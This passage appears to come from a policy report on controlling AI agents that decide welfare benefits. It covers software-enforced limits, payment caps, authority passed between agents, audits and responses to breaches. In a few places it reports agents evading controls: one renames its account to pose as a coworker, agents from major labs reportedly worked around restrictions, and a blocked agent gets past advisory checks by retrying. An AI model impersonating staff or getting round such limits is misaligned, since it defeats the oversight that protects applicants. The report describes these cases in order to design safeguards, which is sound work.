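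But real errors aren't independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) notes that models' accuracy changes during a task and that they may correct their own mistakes. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the average success rate of ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, but was 52.1% on very long ones. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew an earlier hypothesis that agents fail at a constant rate, and now thinks that the risk of failure declines as a task continues. This doesn't necessarily contradict Mittal's finding that average accuracy per step fell during a task, because that average includes steps taken after an agent had gone wrong, while Ord's rate concerns only agents that haven't failed yet. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent errors a "useful null model", meaning a baseline to compare real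 results with, and the 82% figure is best read as such a baseline too.

Checks along the way can keep errors from accumulating. Suppose the agency checks the work after every five steps, and catches and corrects 80% of the five-step blocks that contain an error. The chance of finishing without an error rises from 82% to 96%. A single check at the end would have to catch 80% of the faulty cases to do as well, and it probably wouldn't. If the agent misreads a payslip in the first step, the wrong figure still conflicts with the one on the application form right after that step. By the end, the calculation, the decision and the letter all match the wrong figure, and the agent may have taken actions that nobody can undo.

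Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original fault typically appeared about a fifth of the way through, which supports checking early. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31% of runs, something flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. A failed check should therefore stop the agent rather than only log a warning.

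Wang and colleagues judge that independent checks of the unused evidence would have caught most of these failures, though they didn't test this. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs, mainly because the agent would often have followed the same faulty plan again.

### Instructions in a prompt and limits in software

The agency could simply write in the agent's prompt, "Do not send a refusal until a caseworker has signed it." The alternative is to put the limit in the software that carries out the agent's actions. A language model can't send a letter by itself. It asks another program to send one, and that program can refuse. Limits of this kind include:

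- permissions, such as access to one applicant's tax records
- value caps, such as 5,000 euros for a single payment
- required sequences, such as checking the form against the payslip before proposing a decision
- approval before an irreversible step, such as a signature before a refusal

IMDA prefers such controls for higher-risk actions because agents may bypass or "forget" instructions in a prompt. It recommends using a model as the safeguard where fixed rules can't define the risk well, for example to detect harmful content.

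Putting the policy in an agent's prompt helps. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 broke the policy in over 98% of "threat episodes" when it hadn't seen it, and in 13 to 15% when the policy was in its prompt. It also wrongly refused about 9% of harmless requests. That is a large improvement, but with that failure rate, a prompt is still a weak safeguard for decisions such as refusing someone benefits.

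*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter method. The agent writes a plan, and a program checks whether the plan could break any of the formal rules. During the task, another program checks each action, and the order of actions, before the action is carried out. On 50 simulated airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 with the policy only in its prompt broke no rules in 82% of tasks, and completed 52% of tasks without breaking a rule. With Soteria, it broke no rules in any task and completed 88%. The plan probably helped because a blocked agent could see what it was still allowed to do.

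The method has limits too:

- The average cost per airline task rose from $0.32 to $0.80.
- On a set of long tasks with files and documents, the same model completed only 18.6%.
- "No violations" means no violations of the rules the software enforces. He and colleagues checked those rules by hand, and still had to correct some and add others while auditing the results.

A few simple checks can also enforce limits. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four checks placed between an airline agent and its database. Without them, 78% of a small model's failures left the database wrong without any error message. The checks raised the small model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% and the stronger GPT-5.2's from 61.2% to 71.6%, although nobody has replicated the GPT-5.2 result. They were especially useful when a customer lied to get a cancellation, because they used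 the booking record rather than the customer's claims. But almost all the benefit came from one check, and another, on baggage, was wrong in 40 of the 42 cases in which it blocked something.

Turning a written policy into software is hard. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, used a language model to draft rules from an airline's policy, and had to repair or reject 37% of them because they couldn't work. One required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action, which blocked the lookups needed for authentication. At the benefits agency, a rule that a caseworker must review the file before the agent does anything would stop the agent from preparing the file.

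Checking only the last action can also miss a step that the agent skipped earlier. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tracked the whole required procedure in three customer-service settings. The share of tasks that an agent got right in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%. However, the tested version mainly gave advice. An agent that was blocked once could ignore the advice and succeed by immediately trying again.

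In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had sometimes worked around restrictions, so escalation can't rest on the agent's judgment alone. But in *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue for building rules into the agent's reasoning, so that it considers them before acting, as good employees do. They concede that a model may answer the same question differently on different runs, and that hostile text can manipulate it. Their approach suits questions that fixed rules can't settle, such as whether an applicant had a good reason for missing a deadline. The agency can use both approaches if the agent can refer extra cases to a caseworker but can't waive a referral that the software requires.

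Software limits also can't ensure that a decision is correct. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness", and a program can confirm that a signature is valid without checking how many months the payslip covers. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) adds that a check at the end doesn't control which options the agent put forward. If the agent chose what the caseworker sees, it could leave out the tax record that contradicts the payslip. The agency should therefore have ordinary software assemble the review file from a fixed list of documents.

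### A rule that blocks the letter

The agency's rule for refusals might look like this in plain pseudocode:

```
BEFORE the agent sends a letter or changes a claim:

  IF the action refuses, reduces, stops or closes a claim:

    ALLOW it only if
      a person on the reviewer list has signed this refusal
      AND that person used their own login
      AND they opened the form and the payslip
      AND the file and letter have not changed since
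      AND they have signed no more than 18 refusals today

    OTHERWISE
      block the action
      send the claim to a reviewer
      continue any existing payments

  IF this check cannot run:
      block the action and alert the duty manager
```

The word "closes" covers claims that would otherwise lapse without being refused. The limit of 18 signatures allows 20 minutes for each review in a six-hour day, and prevents anyone from signing hundreds of refusals in a batch. If someone changes the letter after the caseworker signs it, the signature no longer counts.

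Reddy and colleagues designed their checks to let an action through if the check itself crashed. That avoids needless interruptions, but the agency should block a refusal when a check crashes, as the last two lines require. The two-week limit for new claims, followed by a provisional payment, should apply to blocked refusals too.

The rule works only if the software can recognise a refusal. If the agent had a general tool for sending messages, it could tell an applicant in an ordinary email that she didn't qualify. The agent should therefore have a separate tool for each type of letter, with fixed wording for everything except the facts and reasons, and no other way to write to applicants.

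The login requirement matters because a name is easy to fake. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, for information. The agent, logged in as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. An agent with similar rights at the benefits agency could give itself a reviewer's name, even without intending to deceive, so it should have no permission to edit staff accounts.

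### Why caps must cover totals

A cap on each payment doesn't limit how much an agent can spend in total. Suppose the agency approves about 320 claims a day with an average first payment of 600 euros, which comes to about 192,000 euros a day. If a fault made the agent pay everyone 4,900 euros, every payment would be under the 5,000-euro cap, but the agency would pay out almost 1.6 million euros in a day. With an additional cap of 250,000 euros a day, the agent would have to stop after 51 payments.

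Terminal 3, a data privacy company in one of IMDA's case studies, uses both kinds of cap for the agent that runs its payroll. Each expense claim has a limit, and the combined bank transfer has a ceiling equal to base salaries plus a margin. The human resources director sets these limits before each monthly run, and secure hardware blocks anything outside them. The case study gives no figures for how well this works.

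The benefits agency also needs a cap on the total paid to each person, since an agent could split a 12,000-euro payment into three payments of 4,000. All copies of the agent have to share one daily cap, because ten copies with separate caps of 250,000 euros could spend 2.5 million a day. The software should deduct each payment from the amount left under the shared cap before sending it. Otherwise, two copies could both spend the last 5,000 euros.

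Totals also matter for actions other than payments. One request for a payslip is harmless, but someone asked for the same payslip five times may give up on their claim. Caps can also do harm. For example, if claims rise after a factory closes, an agent that reaches its cap will stop paying people who qualify. A manager should be able to raise the cap the same day, but the agent should not be able to raise it itself.

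### How authority passes between agents

IMDA's four levels of human involvement range from approval of every action to an audit afterwards, and different steps of the same agent's work can have different levels. The agency could let its agent read records subject only to a later audit, require approval for payments above 5,000 euros, and have a caseworker approve every refusal.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, does something similar. It can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. Connecting an external tool for the first time triggers a separate check. Permanent approval may make sense for a routine command, but each decision to refuse someone needs separate approval.

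IMDA recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity, linked to a person, department or supervising agent responsible for it. Its records should show whether it was acting independently or for a particular person. Its permissions should cover only what the task requires, expire, and not be transferable. People who authorise an agent shouldn't be able to give it more access than they have themselves.

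These rules become harder to apply when agents give work to other agents. Suppose the agency's main agent uses one agent to read documents and another to send letters. The document agent can't send letters, but it could ask the letter agent to send one. If the letter agent acted on every request from another agent, the document agent could in effect send letters too. The letter agent's software should therefore look up the caseworker's signature itself rather than rely on another agent's statement that it exists. Every request should also include the claim number and the identity of the agent that started the work, so that permission to work on one claim can't be used for another.

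IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems have difficulty with agents that start other agents, or that act for several people with different permissions. Until those systems improve, the agency could forbid its agents from creating others and keep a fixed list of what each agent may ask of each other agent.

### What happens when the model changes?

A new model can invalidate the agency's test results even if nobody changes the agent's tools or rules. The signature requirement would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the model. In He and colleagues' airline tests, none of four models broke the enforced rules, but their success rates ranged from 60% to 88%. So after switching models, the agency would know that no refusal could go out unsigned, but not how many of the proposed refusals were wrong.

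The checks may also need to be reviewed when the model or the database changes. Reddy and colleagues, who chose their checks using the small model, warn that checks tuned on one model may block too much on another. With GPT-5.2, their results got worse on three tasks in which the checks had blocked something. A change to the database could do more damage, for example if a check still looked for a signature in a field that no longer existed.

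IMDA suggests a full review for a model update and a lighter one for minor changes such as refining a prompt. That seems too lenient for decisions about people, because in the mortgage tests a general instruction to be fair increased one model's gap between neighbourhoods. The agency should at least test every prompt change on past cases.

It can do this with little work by running the old and new versions on the same 1,000 recent applications, in a copy of the system that can't send letters or payments. Staff then read only the files on which the two versions disagree. Suppose there are 60, and the old version was right on 40 and the new one on 20. The update would add about 200 mistakes a month, and a 40-to-20 split would rarely arise by chance.

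This comparison won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the agency still has to re-examine a random sample. It should also include extra applications from Group B, which would otherwise make up only about 200 of the 1,000. Old files also can't fully test an agent that requests documents, because if the new version asks for something different, nobody knows what the applicant would have sent.

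### Who is responsible for what?

At least three organisations may have a part in the same refusal. The duties should follow what each one can control:

| Organisation | What it controls | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The language model and its updates | Describe known weaknesses and give notice before changing or retiring a version |
| Provider | The agent's prompts, tools and built-in checks | Test each new version on benefit claims, report the results by group and log every action |
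| Deployer (the agency) | Limits, permissions, reviewers and the decision to use the agent | Test on its own claims, staff the reviews and stop the agent when it breaches a limit |

IMDA's description of the supply chain also includes the companies that supply platforms and tools, and one organisation may have several roles. IMDA advises deployers to cover security, performance and data protection in their contracts, and to ask for features such as separate identities for agents and logs of their actions. If a supplier can't offer these, the deployer should consider another product or restrict what the agent can access. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, confines outside vendors' agents to the vendors' own systems by default.

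Suppose the model maker releases an update that reads foreign payslips less well, the provider adopts it without testing payslips, and the agency doesn't notice for a month. Each could blame one of the others. The DRCF says that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility to comply with the law, so the agency can't refer a refused applicant to the model maker. It should correct the decision and pay what it owes her, then try to recover the cost from the provider. That will be much easier if the agency's contract with the provider required it to test updates on foreign payslips.

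The agency should keep control of the reviewer list, the logins and the caps, even if the provider runs everything else. Otherwise, a provider's software update could remove the signature requirement without anyone at the agency agreeing.

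## How can outsiders check the limits, and what should happen when one is broken?

A deployer that measures its own agent has reason to prefer good results, because it loses time and money if the agent has to stop. It also chooses the sample and trains the people who re-examine it. A regulator, public auditor or researcher therefore needs a way to check the figures independently.

### Four methods

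| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Re-decide a random sample of cases | Complete files and people who know the rules | Rare faults, and evidence that never reached the file |
| Send matched test applications | A way to submit invented applications | Faults that the invented files don't trigger |
| Analyse the logs | A record of every action, with dates and software versions | Whether a recorded fact is true |
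| Monitor continuously | A regular feed of decisions and re-examined cases | Mistakes in cases that nobody re-examines |

Re-deciding cases is the only one of these methods that directly measures how many real applicants the agent wrongly refused. The auditor should draw the sample herself from the full list of decisions. The people who re-decide the cases shouldn't see the agent's answer, and at the invented benefits agency at least one of them should be able to read foreign payslips. They should also phone some applicants, because the file won't show whether an applicant had a document the agent never asked for.

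Matched applications work like the paired tests of language models, but they can test the agency's whole process. An auditor could submit 100 pairs of applications. The two applications in each pair would state the same income, but one would include a domestic payslip and the other a foreign one. Suppose the agency refuses only the foreign version in 15 pairs and only the domestic version in two. If the payslip's origin made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The auditor also knows the right answers, since she invented the applicants. But invented people have no tax records, and a false benefit claim may be a crime, so she needs legal authority or a test copy of the system. If she uses a test copy, she has to confirm that it runs the same model and prompts as the real system.

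Logs cover every case, which helps when checking small groups. Outsiders can use them to find out whether the agent asks one group for the same document twice as often as others, or whether more of that group's claims lapse. If a payslip covered two months but the agent recorded the income as monthly, the logs won't show the error.

Agencies also have to keep the logs until the audit. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* states that an American agency's use of an AI platform does not in itself create federal records. Agencies may destroy some "intermediary" records as soon as the next record exists. An agent's working notes might fall into that category once the decision letter exists, so a regulator should specify before launch which logs the agency must keep.

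Auditors can't check systems they don't know about. The US tax authority, the IRS, listed 126 active AI uses in June 2025, but GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the list was incomplete. Even a public auditor may not get the evidence it asks for. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) reports that four agencies gave GAO incomplete information and two didn't engage with it. That audit concerned data security, but the same could happen in an audit of automated decisions. Missing evidence should therefore count as a breach of the limit, because otherwise a deployer with bad results could benefit from withholding them.

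All four methods can also miss people who never applied. If the agency's chatbot wrongly tells someone that she probably doesn't qualify, she may not apply, and there would be no application to sample. Kearney and colleagues found that two models were less likely to tell women that they were eligible for benefits. Auditors can have testers ask the chatbot whether they should apply. They can also compare the number of applicants in each group with an estimate, from a survey or tax data, of how many qualify.

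### How many cases does an auditor need?

Suppose the limit is that fewer than 5% of denials may be wrong. An auditor who checks 59 randomly drawn denials and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident that the system meets the limit. If 5% of denials were wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes in n denials would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. For a limit of 1%, the auditor would need 299 denials without a mistake.

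A test that allows no errors often fails good agents. An agent that got 2% of its denials wrong would be well within the 5% limit but would still fail the test 70% of the time. An auditor can get equally strong evidence by drawing a larger sample of 181 denials and allowing up to four errors, and the same agent would then pass about 70% of the time. The benefits agency's agent would almost certainly fail either test, since about one in seven of its denials is wrong.

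To compare the groups, an auditor could sample 100 denials from each. On average she would find about 10 mistakes in Group A and 26 in Group B, and the difference would be statistically significant about 87% of the time.

The agency's 7% limit applies to the wrong-denial rate, the share of eligible people whom the agent denied, so the auditor also needs to estimate how many eligible people it approved. Few approvals are wrong, so counting them all as correct gives a good estimate. If 26 of 100 sampled denials in Group B are wrong, the group has about 208 wrong denials out of 800. Adding its 1,200 approvals gives a wrong-denial rate of 208 in 1,408, or 14.8%, with a plausible range of about 11% to 19%, all of it above the limit. At 20 minutes a file, the auditor can show the breach with about 33 hours of review.

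Small breaches are much harder to prove than large ones. For an 80% chance of showing that a rate is above 7%, an auditor needs about 80 eligible applicants if the true rate is 15%, but about 4,200 if it is 8%. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) reports experiments on standard datasets in which audits often ended without a result when a system's gap was close to the limit. Seeing the system's scores as well as its decisions sometimes saved many queries, but it helped little near the limit. A rule therefore has to specify what happens after an inconclusive audit.

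### Checking again every month

An ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data. If an auditor tests each month's data separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, an agent with no gap has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. Testing all the data collected so far each month lowers this to about 20%, still four times the intended 5%.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that an auditor can check as often as she likes. She imagines starting with one euro and betting that the agent treats one group worse. A simplified version for the agency would take one eligible applicant from each group at a time:

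- If the agent refused only the person in Group B, her money grows by half.
- If it refused only the person in Group A, she loses half.
- If it refused both or neither, nothing changes.

If the groups have the same wrong-denial rate, the bet is fair, and she has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 euros, however long she plays. She can therefore report a gap as soon as she has 20 euros. At the agency's actual rates of 4.0% and 15%, reaching that amount would take about 90 pairs on average. Chugg and colleagues also adapt the method to limits that permit a small gap and to systems that change over time.

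### How auditors learn who belongs to which group

The simplest way is to ask applicants. The agency can put the question on a separate form that neither the agent nor the caseworkers see. But some people won't answer, perhaps because they fear the answer will count against them. If those who fear discrimination most are also the ones the agent treats worst, the measured gap will be too small.

Auditors can also infer an applicant's group from how common their surname is in each group and the make-up of their neighbourhood. Suppose this method correctly identifies 80% of the eligible people in Group B and wrongly assigns 5% of those in Group A to Group B. If those errors are unrelated to the agent's decisions, the measured wrong-denial rates would be 4.5% for Group A and 12.7% for Group B, and the gap would shrink from 11 points to about eight. The errors could also exaggerate the gap. For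 example, someone from Group B with a typical Group A name and address may be less likely to have a foreign payslip, and the method would count that person's correct approval in Group A. An auditor can estimate these errors by asking a few hundred applicants which group they belong to and comparing their answers with the inferred groups.

European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. The AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 extended that permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. An organisation may process sensitive data for this purpose only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. It must also protect the data, restrict access,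 record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

The permission is of limited use for outside audits because it doesn't require anyone to look for bias, so a deployer that would rather not know can choose not to collect the data. An organisation that does collect it is not allowed to give "other parties" access, and it isn't clear whether an independent auditor counts as one. The agency could avoid this problem by having the auditor re-decide cases without knowing anyone's group. The agency would then match the auditor's answers with its own group data and publish the totals. The auditor could check that calculation by running the agency's software on invented records.

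### Who should set the numbers, and who should check them?

A lower limit on wrongful denials usually means more wrongful approvals or more spending on caseworkers. An elected legislature has the best claim to make that choice, and Congress did so when it wrote the 6% threshold for food-aid payment errors into law. But legislatures are slow to revise limits and can't set one for every kind of decision.

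A regulator can compare deployers and adjust a limit as evidence comes in, although Colorado's insurance regulator left its five-point test in draft for over two years. A standards body is well placed to define how to draw a sample or count a lapsed claim, but its expertise in measurement doesn't give it authority over how many people an agency may wrongly refuse. The deployer knows its own cases best but also has the most to gain from a loose limit.

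The legislature should probably decide which mistakes matter most and set an upper limit on them. The regulator could then set a limit for each kind of decision, using a standard method of measurement, and let deployers choose stricter ones. Until it has enough data, it could approve or reject limits that deployers propose. It should revise the limits on fixed dates and announce changes before the period they cover, so that nobody can loosen a limit after seeing a bad result.

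Auditors' independence matters as much as the figures they report. Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers commission their own bias audits, so an auditor who reports bad results may lose a client. A regulator could instead assign auditors, pay them from a fund that all deployers contribute to, and bar them from selling other services to the organisations they audit.

Outsiders can recheck just some of the cases that the deployer has already re-examined, as federal reviewers do in American food aid. If the benefits agency's own staff found 13 mistakes in 100 of Group B's denials and an outsider found 26 in the same files, the regulator would know not to rely on the agency's figures.

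### How a deployer could game an audit

A deployer can pass many audits by choosing which measure is used, as the agency could with its impact ratio of 0.86, or which period it covers. If an agent's wrong-denial rate is 5% for nine months and 12% for three, the average for the year is 6.75%, within a 7% limit. The limit should therefore apply to each month with enough cases, as well as to the year.

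The auditor should sample decisions from months that have already passed, because an agency that knows when the audit is coming can put extra caseworkers on the queue that month. An agency might also release a new version of the agent and argue that the bad results no longer apply. A regulator can keep any restrictions in place until the new version has passed its own test.

### What American agencies did when the deadline came

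A deployer can also escape a limit by deciding that it doesn't apply, for example under memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued in April 2025. The memorandum covers high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or significant effect. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when its output plays that role in deciding on federal benefits or detecting benefits fraud.

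Agencies must test these systems before launch, assess their impact, monitor them and train the staff who use them. Agencies must also provide human oversight, a way to give feedback and, where appropriate, a timely human review and a chance to appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to document this, and had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that didn't comply. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risks or unacceptably impede critical operations.

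OMB set no maximum for error rates or for gaps between groups. An agency could probably comply by testing a system and writing a plan for its faults, even if the system still refused 15% of eligible people in one group. The independent reviewer OMB requires is an employee of the same agency.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on 28 agencies that the outlet contacted about the deadline. The results were mixed:

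- The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short.
- Veterans Affairs recorded safeguards for 90 high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage.
- NASA said it complied, but its inventory listed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review.
- The Energy Department relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact, which exempted them.
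- Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had posted no update.

Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, it downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the list of the tool's safeguards. It moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot", although the tool had been operational since September 2025. But it also retired three high-impact tools: one that detected people in distress in the water, one that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond, and one that screened résumés.

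The high-impact label matters because few uses have it, only 12% of about 3,600 across the government, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies decided that another 110 uses weren't high-impact even though OMB's categories presume they are, often because the AI wasn't a "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, suggests that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, the health department didn't apply the label to a planned tool that would do "the first cut at scoring" scholarship essays.

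The exemption may come to cover more systems. In August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The office reasons that when an official independently reviews the evidence, that review justifies the decision, rather than the AI's output. Because reviewers often follow wrong advice, someone would have to test whether officials do review the evidence independently, but an agency that accepts the office's reasoning no longer has to run that test.

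Outside scrutiny has corrected some of these judgments. The Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency had left a pilot for detecting loan fraud out of its inventory, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent. The agency has since agreed to create a process for identifying high-impact uses.

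The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), an advocacy group, describes the first year as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice", which seems fair. The threat of a shutdown led some agencies to act, but agencies could also avoid a shutdown by changing a label they controlled. The inventories don't include reasons for these changes, and some were probably right, since a general office assistant may not decide anything about anyone. A better rule would require agencies to publish a reason for every downgrade and keep the old entry visible, and would let an outsider reverse the decision.

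### Graded responses to a breach

If the only consequence is to switch a system off, the deployer has a strong reason to deny that there is a breach, and the regulator may hesitate to declare one. Smaller steps are easier to use early. For the benefits agency, they might look like this:

| What the audit finds | What happens |
|---|---|
| A rate above the limit that could be due to chance | Caseworkers check more of those cases, and the auditor enlarges the sample |
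| A clear breach in one type of case | The agent stops deciding that type |
| A clear breach across several types, or missing evidence | The agent stops refusing anyone |
| People have already lost money | The agency reopens past refusals and pays compensation |

The result should trigger the early steps automatically, because regulators can be slow. Under the amended AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office will supervise most providers that build both an agent and its underlying model. A national authority that suspects such a provider of a breach can ask the AI Office to act, but may wait four months to learn whether it will. In that time, the benefits agency's agent would wrongly refuse another 1,760 people.

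A complete shutdown can also hurt applicants. Caseworkers would have to decide all 10,000 applications a month, which would take 28 caseworkers even at 20 minutes per application. If the agent can still approve applications but not refuse them, nine caseworkers can handle the 3,200 it would have denied, and everyone else still gets an answer on time.

Stopping the agent doesn't help people it has already refused, so the agency should go back to the last audit the agent clearly passed and reopen all refusals since then without waiting for anyone to ask. If that audit was six months ago, caseworkers would have 19,200 refusals to read, 2,640 of them wrong, at a cost of €288,000. If they caught 60% of the mistakes, they would find 1,584 wrongly refused people. At €3,000 of harm each, the harm repaired would exceed the cost of the review even if late payment repaired only a tenth of it. It makes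 sense to start with cases involving foreign payslips, where the share of mistakes is probably highest. An agency that deletes its logs after six months, the minimum retention period under the AI Act, might struggle to go back any further.

Back payments with interest don't fully compensate someone who lost their flat after being wrongly refused. The agency could also pay a fixed sum to everyone it wrongly refused, without requiring proof of loss, and let people with larger losses claim more. It would then bear some of the cost of the harm it causes, which it might otherwise ignore when deciding how many reviewers to hire. But paying for each mistake it finds would give the agency a reason not to look for them. To fix this, the regulator could estimate the number of mistakes from the auditor's sample, charge the agency for them, and return the money as the agency finds and compensates the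 people affected.

Before the agent can refuse people again, it should pass a new test on recent cases, including many of the type it got wrong. The regulator also has to limit the number of attempts. An agent that gets exactly 5% of denials wrong has only about a 5% chance of passing the test of 59 denials. If the agency could repeat the test 20 times with new samples, the agent would have a 63% chance of passing at least once without improving.
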